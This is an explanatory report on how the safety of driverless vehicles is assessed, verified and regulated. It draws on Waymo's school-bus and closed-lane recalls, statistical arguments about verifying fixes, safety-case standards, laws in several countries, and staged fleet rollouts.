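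Suppose 100 vehicles pass a badly marked lane closure in one night. If each human driver independently has a 1% chance of entering it, one vehicle enters on an average night, and five or more enter on fewer than one night in 250. Now suppose all 100 vehicles run the same driving software, and one such closure in 100 confuses it, so that every vehicle enters. The average is still one entry per closure, but all the entries happen at the same site, where the road crew faces 100 vehicles in one night.

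Real cars arrive at different moments and in different traffic, so they won't all respond identically, but seven entries in a day are hard to explain as unrelated mistakes. Waymo's filing doesn't give the number of cars that passed the same closures correctly, which would show how consistent the error was.

A shared program also makes errors easier to correct than human drivers' habits. In November 2025, Waymo updated about 3,000 cars in 12 days. If the company notices the first car that enters a closure, it can also route the others around that closure. But fast updates can spread new faults too. The August 2025 release reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and the first known school-bus incident followed within days.

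### Why the crash rate didn't reveal the problem

Waymo reports no collisions from the school-bus fault or from the closed-lane incidents in its November recall, so neither added to its crash rate.

Even a few injuries would have been hard to detect in the overall crash rate. At its usual rate, Waymo's fleet has about 13 injury crashes in 20 million miles, give or take 4 by chance. If its cars illegally passed 30 school buses over that distance and each pass had a 1% chance of injuring a child, the expected number of injury crashes would rise by only 0.3.

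The lack of collisions is also weak evidence that the behaviour is safe. If all 25 passes recorded by the Austin and Atlanta schools ended without a collision, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 12% on the collision risk per pass. For the 11 closed-lane incidents of the autumn, the limit is about 24%.

Waymo argued in its filing that the sensors for detecting and avoiding pedestrians were fully working while the cars passed the buses. That makes a pass less dangerous than one by a human driver who hasn't noticed the bus. But the faulty cars could stop and then set off again, and a child who has seen one stop may think it is safe to cross.

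Traffic violations reveal such faults sooner than crashes do. But the count includes only violations that somebody notices, and a police officer may write one citation for many illegal passes.

### How long does it take to verify a fix?

Engineers can test a fix by replaying the recorded incidents in simulation, varying the details, and staging similar scenes on a test track. These tests can show that the fix removes the cause the engineers found, but it takes longer to establish whether the fleet has stopped making the mistake on real roads.

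Let *r* be the number of incidents per day before the fix. To show with 95% confidence that the rate has fallen to 1/*k* of its old value, the fleet has to go without an incident for about

3*k*/*r* days

Waymo's 12 school-bus citations fell within 51 days, so *r* is about 0.24.

| Reduction to be shown | School-term days without a citation |
|---|---|
| Any reduction | 13 |
| 90% | 128 |
| 99% | 1,275 |

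The calculation assumes that the old rate is exact and that the fleet stays the same size. Waymo would also replace the software many times during the 1,275 days, which is about three and a half years of driving every day.

By this standard, Waymo's statement about citations is meaningful evidence. The period from the end of March to early November included roughly 140 days of school term, counting weekends, so a clean record over that time suggests that citations have fallen by about 90% since autumn 2025. The fleet also grew, which strengthens the evidence. But citations cover only the violations that police or schools pursued, and the statement's wording suggests that Waymo was still receiving citations in March, four months after the fix.

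The freeway incidents violate another assumption, that incidents occur independently. There were 13 entries in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, but they fell on only three days. If the entries were independent, nine days without one would be enough to show an improvement. If each of the three days counts as one event, because the cars may have met the same closures, it would take 38 days without an entry.

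The cars may have passed even that stricter test. They began returning to freeways on 25 June, and the new recall's list of incidents starts on 1 October. If there were no incidents in between, the fix would have looked successful for 98 days. But calendar days are a poor measure here, because the cars may have met few closures over the summer. *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) described the return as only beginning in late July.

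A count of road closures would be more informative. If the cars had handled 300 different closures correctly, they would probably fail at fewer than one in 100 similar ones. They might still fail at an unusual arrangement of cones, and a large fleet that meets many closures a week would soon encounter one. Waymo has not published how many closures or stopped school buses its cars encounter, so outsiders can't calculate a failure rate for either.

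### Is this how the system is supposed to work?

Waymo generally replies that its cars are still much safer than human drivers. In a statement on the school-bus recall, quoted by The Robot Report, chief safety officer Mauricio Peña cited twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians. He added that high standards mean "recognizing when our behavior should be better".

Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's Safety Board looked at how often human drivers illegally pass school buses. Waymo said that its November 2025 update had made its cars better than human drivers in this situation. That is plausible because many people pass stopped buses, but the recall report contains neither the human rate nor Waymo's. A fair comparison would need the number of illegal passes per encounter with a stopped bus for both human drivers and Waymo's cars.

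A safety advantage, even if proven, would not excuse a known fault that Waymo can repair, but it does affect how drastic the response should be. On Waymo's figures, human drivers have about three more injury crashes per million miles than its cars do. If humans had driven the four million miles that the fleet was covering each week in February, there would have been about 12 more injury crashes a week. Shutting down the whole service over the school-bus fault could therefore hurt more people than it protects. The Austin district's request was much narrower, covering only the times when buses were loading and unloading.

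Monitoring, recalls and restrictions arguably worked as intended. Waymo found the cause of the first school-bus incidents and corrected it within two months. It restricted service the same day as the flood, and in May it restricted freeway driving a day after the Bay Area incidents. Quartz (2026) quotes the company as saying it did so voluntarily. No public report links an injury to the school-bus or closed-lane failures. Aviation safety also relies on reporting and correcting errors before they cause an accident.

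The events of November fit this account less well. Three more cars entered closed lanes on 9 November, four days after the incident near Burlingame, so Waymo had not yet stopped freeway driving everywhere. It announced the national pause only after California had acted. By then it had filed one recall over cars entering freeway construction zones and sent out a fix, so the later entries repeated a known problem.

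People outside Waymo also supplied much of the evidence. NHTSA began its school-bus investigation because of media reports, the Austin district documented violations, and video of the traffic break circulated on social media. Waymo's monitoring found the first known school-bus incident, but there is no public figure for how many incidents it misses. NHTSA's standing order covers only crashes, so NHTSA may never learn of an illegal pass without a crash unless Waymo, a school or a bystander reports it.

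## What evidence is required before the human driver is removed?

To justify removing the driver, developers combine several kinds of evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. No single kind is enough, because a new software release has no crash record yet and a simulator contains only the situations its developers thought of. Several newer laws require a safety case but largely let the developer propose how much risk is acceptable.

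### From a claim to its evidence

A safety case starts with a claim, for example that a lorry can safely drive itself between Dallas and Houston. The developer divides this into narrower claims until each is small enough for a test or an analysis to support. Aurora, which operates driverless lorries in Texas, notes in its *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025) that the nuclear, aviation and rail industries already use this method. The company keeps a separate case for each use. While a person sits in the cab, the case includes claims about that person's training and ability to take control. Once the person leaves, those claims no longer apply, and the company needs other evidence for every hazard the person was there to handle.

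Accurate evidence can still fail to support a claim. If a car detected all of 10,000 test pedestrians, it will probably detect pedestrians on the road too, provided the test pedestrians were enough like real ones. Reviewers have to examine that similarity as well as the test results.

The claim in a branch for heavy rain might be that a car is acceptably safe at 45 mph in rain of up to 10 mm an hour (these figures are invented). The stopping-distance formula from Vassilev and colleagues gives 104 metres at that speed on slippery wet asphalt, so the car has to detect a stopped vehicle from farther away than that.

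| Narrower claim | Evidence before launch | Check during service |
|---|---|---|
| The sensors detect a stopped vehicle at 120 m in this rain | Track tests under sprinklers, recorded drives in rain | Distance of first detection on rainy trips |
| The car stops within 104 m | Braking tests with worn tyres on wet asphalt | Measured grip and braking distances |
| Cleaning keeps the lenses clear | Tests with spray and mud | How often cleaning fails |
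| The car recognises heavier rain and slows down or stops somewhere safe | Simulated cloudbursts, pull-over tests on a track | Trips at full speed where weather stations recorded more than 10 mm an hour |

The tests also determine the operating limit. If the detection range falls to 80 metres in 20 mm of rain an hour, the car must slow to about 38 mph or stay off the road. Aurora had not finished validating its commercial lorries for rain when they began driverless service in 2025. Tomorrow's World Today reported that the lorries monitored the weather along the route and pulled off the road if it turned bad.

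After launch, the company has to keep checking whether the assumptions in the case still hold. Suppose the rain branch assumes that cars detect a stopped vehicle too late no more than once in 10,000 rainy miles. Over 50,000 rainy miles, the company would then expect at most five late detections. If the assumption were true, twelve or more would occur only about once in 200 times. A count of twelve therefore means the assumption is probably wrong, and the company should tighten the rain limit until it knows why. Aurora monitors hard braking in a similar way. A single instance of hard braking may be a success, but a rising rate prompts an investigation.

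Monitoring works only for assumptions that someone wrote down. The table doesn't include water too deep to cross, the hazard behind one of Waymo's recalls, so a reviewer would have to notice the omission.

### What the standards require

ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise although nothing is broken, such as a working camera that can't see through fog. (An older standard, ISO 26262, deals with faults.) It sorts situations by whether the developer knows about them and whether they are hazardous for the system. Aurora gives an example of each:

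| | Harmless | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | A broken-down vehicle on the shoulder, which its lorries pass every day | Ice, which its system is not designed for |
| **Unknown** | A helicopter landing on the highway, which the lorry should avoid without specific training | A lorry carrying a wind-turbine blade, if no engineer had ever considered one |

The examples in the bottom row have to be artificial, because a situation is no longer unknown once someone can name it. Developers look for unknown hazards through analysis, simulation and road tests. They then change the system or keep it away from the hazard, as Aurora does by not sending lorries out on icy roads. They can't count the remaining unknown hazards, but they can estimate them roughly by applying the Good–Turing method to a log of surprises.

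UL 4600 requires a safety case for an autonomous product. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes it as non-prescriptive, meaning it doesn't dictate which technology or tests the developer uses. ISO 34502 provides a framework for testing by scenario. For instance, a developer could vary the speed of a car that cuts in ahead, the gap and how sharply the car moves over, and look for combinations that cause a crash.

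None of these standards sets a maximum rate of crashes or deaths. Under ISO 21448, the developer chooses its own acceptance criteria and must justify them. A company could follow all the standards conscientiously and still launch a car that many people would consider too dangerous.

### How Waymo approves a release

Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, list twelve criteria that Waymo uses to approve a new release.

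| Subject | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Crashes | Avoiding collisions that others start, predicted collision rate, behaviour near pedestrians and cyclists, situations likely to cause severe injury |
| Everyday driving | Obeying traffic rules, not stopping or getting stranded in bad places |
| Design | Hazard analysis, cybersecurity, tests of each requirement |
| Known problems | Worst plausible harm from each bug, unresolved risks, monitoring on the road |

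Some of these criteria measure the car's driving, and others measure how thorough the staff's work has been. Waymo predicts the collision rate from real collisions, near misses and simulated outcomes, then compares it with an adjusted human benchmark. For important traffic rules, it may measure the share of encounters in which the car complies, a figure missing from its public record on school buses.

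Each method has an owner, who proposes targets and reports on the release. A committee of senior leaders uses the reports to make a recommendation, and Waymo's Safety Board approves the targets and the release. The board can also limit the weather in which the release may be used, how quickly it is rolled out across the fleet, and how many miles may be driven with it in each city.

The targets depend on the judgement and expertise of Waymo's own staff. Favarò and colleagues don't disclose them, and write that industry and regulators still need to agree on minimum benchmarks. The board also uses judgement to weigh the twelve results against one another. According to Favarò and colleagues, nobody can yet combine such different risks into a single number, and no criterion formally outranks the rest. The board seldom bases its decision on a single failing indicator, though single events have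 blocked releases.

Aurora leaves similar room for judgement. If a requirement fails its test, the company's Safety Review Board can have engineers fix the problem or reduce the risk. It can also accept the risk, so a finished safety case may contain failed tests.

This flexibility is hard to avoid, because no formula can sensibly weigh a hacking risk against a tendency to block traffic. But outsiders can't tell whether a release passed comfortably or narrowly, and everyone who decides works for the company that wants to launch it. Waymo reduces this conflict of interest somewhat by having people outside the testing teams write its safety case. It also hired the certification company TÜV SÜD to audit the safety case programme. Waymo (2025) announced in November that the auditors had read policies, interviewed staff and confirmed that the programme followed industry guidance. The audit covered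 the company's procedures, and a company with good procedures can still approve a faulty release. Waymo was still installing its fix for the school-bus fault in the month it announced the audit.

### What the law requires

| Jurisdiction | Approval before driverless use | Main test | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (federal) | None | No defect that poses an unreasonable risk | In force |
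| California | State permits | Test miles and a safety case | New rules approved 28 April 2026 |
| United Kingdom | Government authorisation | As safe as careful and competent human drivers | Principles in draft, secondary legislation due by the second half of 2027 |
| UN Regulation | Type approval by a national authority | At least as safe as a competent and careful human driver | Adoption possible from the end of January 2027 |
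| China | Government market access, plus local permits | Mandatory national standard | Standard takes effect 1 July 2027 |

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards, which cover equipment such as brakes and lights but include no driving test. NHTSA encourages developers to publish a safety self-assessment, such as Aurora's report, but does not require one. Its main power is to investigate defects and order recalls after launch. This approach lets new technology onto the road quickly, but some of the safety evidence then comes from incidents on public roads.

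California checks more beforehand. A manufacturer tests with a safety driver, then without one, and then applies for deployment. Each test phase requires 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones, plus "a structured safety case" (Fredly, 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*). The mileage is weak evidence, so the safety case has to provide most of the evidence that the vehicle is safe. By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without an injury crash rule out only injury-crash rates above 60 per million miles, about 16 times the human rate in Waymo's benchmark.

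The California Public Utilities Commission regulates robotaxi services separately, and Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) notes that the new rules don't change the commission's requirements. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* shows that after the state's Department of Motor Vehicles approved a larger operating domain in November 2025, the company still needed the commission to approve an updated passenger safety plan. The department can also withdraw permission, as it did with Waymo's freeway driving.

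The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles that aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, a stricter standard than the average driver. The UK Government's *Automated vehicles* (2026) proposes ten principles, such as responding to hazards early and obeying instructions from the emergency services. The consultation closed on 9 September, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*.

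The draft contains no numerical target because early fleets will be too small to show whether they meet one. It relies instead on observable behaviour, much as a driving test does. This works for people partly because an examiner can assume common sense. Someone who drives well for forty minutes will probably also understand a flagger's signal or stay out of a flood. Assessors can't safely assume the same of software that fails in rare situations, so they have to test those situations directly.

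In June, the United Nations' vehicle-standards forum approved two new sets of rules. One is a global technical regulation, which countries such as the United States and China can choose to adopt into national law. The other is a UN Regulation for countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals, including the UK, Japan and EU members. It requires an audited safety management system, a safety case and monitoring after launch. In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), UN News expected the rules to enter into force in about a month, but the UN Regulation can't take effect that soon. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of it on 30 July, and it counts as adopted six months later only if no more than a fifth of them object.

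The UN Regulation does not specify how to measure a competent and careful driver. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, which is proposed guidance, lets manufacturers explain their own method, such as a model of a reference driver or a list of behaviours, and treats no method as better than another. Two companies could therefore meet the same legal standard with quite different levels of risk.

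China published its first mandatory standard for Level 3 and 4 systems in August. It replaces a voluntary one from 2024 and, according to TechNode, also covers remote assistance. Yicai Global's *China Unveils First Mandatory Standards for L3, L4 Autonomous Driving* describes a requirement that carmakers give regulators a full set of safety documents before launching a model, including an analysis of the risks of automated driving. The standard is not binding until July 2027, and driverless taxis have so far depended on permits from individual cities.

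### How safe is safe enough?

In 2017 Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND compared allowing driverless cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. In nearly all the futures they modelled, allowing the cars earlier saved more lives, because people kept dying in human-driven cars during the wait.

Most of the safety benefit would come from cars that are much safer than human drivers. At the 2013 rate, American drivers have 109 deaths in 10 billion miles, so over that distance a car that is 10% safer saves 11 lives and one that is 90% safer saves 98. For the same annual mileage, getting the much safer car a year sooner saves about as many lives as nine years of the slightly safer one. The argument for early use depends heavily on whether it makes cars improve faster and become common sooner. It may, unless most of the remaining risk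 comes from many different rare situations, since fixing the ones already encountered would then help little. A bad crash can also set a company back, as Cruise's did.

A regulator also couldn't tell when a car had become 10% safer, because by Kalra and Paddock's method, showing that improvement in the death rate takes about 51 billion miles. The policy of launching early therefore means launching on a best guess, and if the car is actually 10% worse, the extra deaths will be just as hard to detect.

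Philip Koopman and others object to relying on the average at all. Courts don't let a spotless record excuse a driver who runs a red light, and they argue that a company's good record shouldn't excuse its car either. This is a strong argument for making the company pay for the harm and repair the fault. It is a weaker argument for keeping a safer fleet off the road, because more people would then get hurt in human-driven cars. Nobody can identify the people a safer fleet spares, but they matter as much as the known victims of its mistakes.

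Average risk can also fall while the risk to one group rises. Suppose 100 people die in crashes with human drivers, 80 of them in vehicles and 20 on foot or on bicycles. Driverless cars then cut deaths in vehicles to 40 but raise deaths among pedestrians and cyclists to 30. Total deaths fall by 30%, while walking and cycling become 50% more dangerous. Pedestrians would have good reason to object, particularly those who never ride in such cars. A regulator can prevent this by checking each group separately, and the UK draft rules out a "disproportionate increase in risk" to any group, though it doesn't define the term. Waymo's record shows no such shift for pedestrians or cyclists, whose injury crashes fell by more than 80%. Some groups, such as children getting off school buses, are too small to show up in the crash statistics.

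New kinds of harm, such as a robotaxi dragging someone or dozens of robotaxis blocking a fire engine, are harder to judge. Any injuries they cause belong in the total with the rest. But human drivers rarely cause such harms, so developers get little warning of them from a human benchmark and have to look for them specifically.

Favarò and colleagues say there is no need to choose between averages and individual events, and that Waymo uses both. Using both is sensible, but it doesn't settle what to do when a release reduces injuries overall and makes one behaviour worse. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) wants a stricter average, with the cars safer than recent accident records show for the same area and type of service. The UK government argues that requiring more than careful and competent driving would delay the cars and their benefits. Kalra and Groves' reasoning is similar.

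The objections are hard to answer for a car that may be only slightly safer than human drivers, because the benefit is small and nobody can verify it. They are weaker against a fleet with 80% fewer injury crashes, but even that record doesn't justify letting one group's risk rise.

### Releasing cars in stages

Operators can limit the harm from a wrong decision by starting small. They commonly begin in a limited area, then add more kinds of weather, then higher speeds. Speed comes late because a car at 65 mph carries nearly seven times as much kinetic energy as it does at 25 mph. Aurora couldn't follow this order because its lorries need highways from the start. Its first release covered the route between Dallas and Houston, the second added night driving, and the third added runs to El Paso, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora Expands Driverless Network for Runs to Phoenix*. A later update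 added rain, fog and strong wind. Such weather had idled the fleet about 40% of the time the year before, according to Overdrive's *Aurora adds 1K-mile 'driverless' lane*.

Suppose an operator stages a new release by capping it at a million miles, and withdraws it at the third injury crash. A release as safe as Waymo's fleet would average about 0.7 injury crashes over that distance, and the operator would withdraw it by mistake about 3% of the time. A release with ten times that crash rate would average 7, and the operator would fail to withdraw it only about 3% of the time. It would usually have its third injury crash within half a million miles. Without the cap, a fleet covering four million miles a week would drive that far in less than a day.

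A release that injures people at the same rate as human drivers would still pass about 27% of the time, and a fault that kills someone once every 100 million miles would have a 1% chance of appearing. Staging is therefore good at catching large mistakes but not rare ones.

Gradual expansion also depends on each stage resembling the previous one and on conditions changing slowly enough for the operator to respond. Those conditions did not hold during the San Francisco power cut in December 2025. Waymo reported in a state filing that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. Years of gradual expansion had given the fleet practice with dark traffic lights, but a small fleet could not have produced hundreds of requests for confirmation at once.

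A sudden change in weather can also put a vehicle in conditions its operator has not yet approved. An operator may plan to allow driving in light rain one season and heavy rain the next, but a cloudburst can turn light rain into heavy rain within a minute. If fifty lorries then pull over on the same stretch of highway, some may find the shoulder full. Operators can rehearse such cases by cutting the remote link to part of a fleet on a test site, or by simulating a storm that reaches every vehicle at once. They have to do this before the fleet is large, because adding vehicles changes the risk even if the roads, weather and software stay the same.
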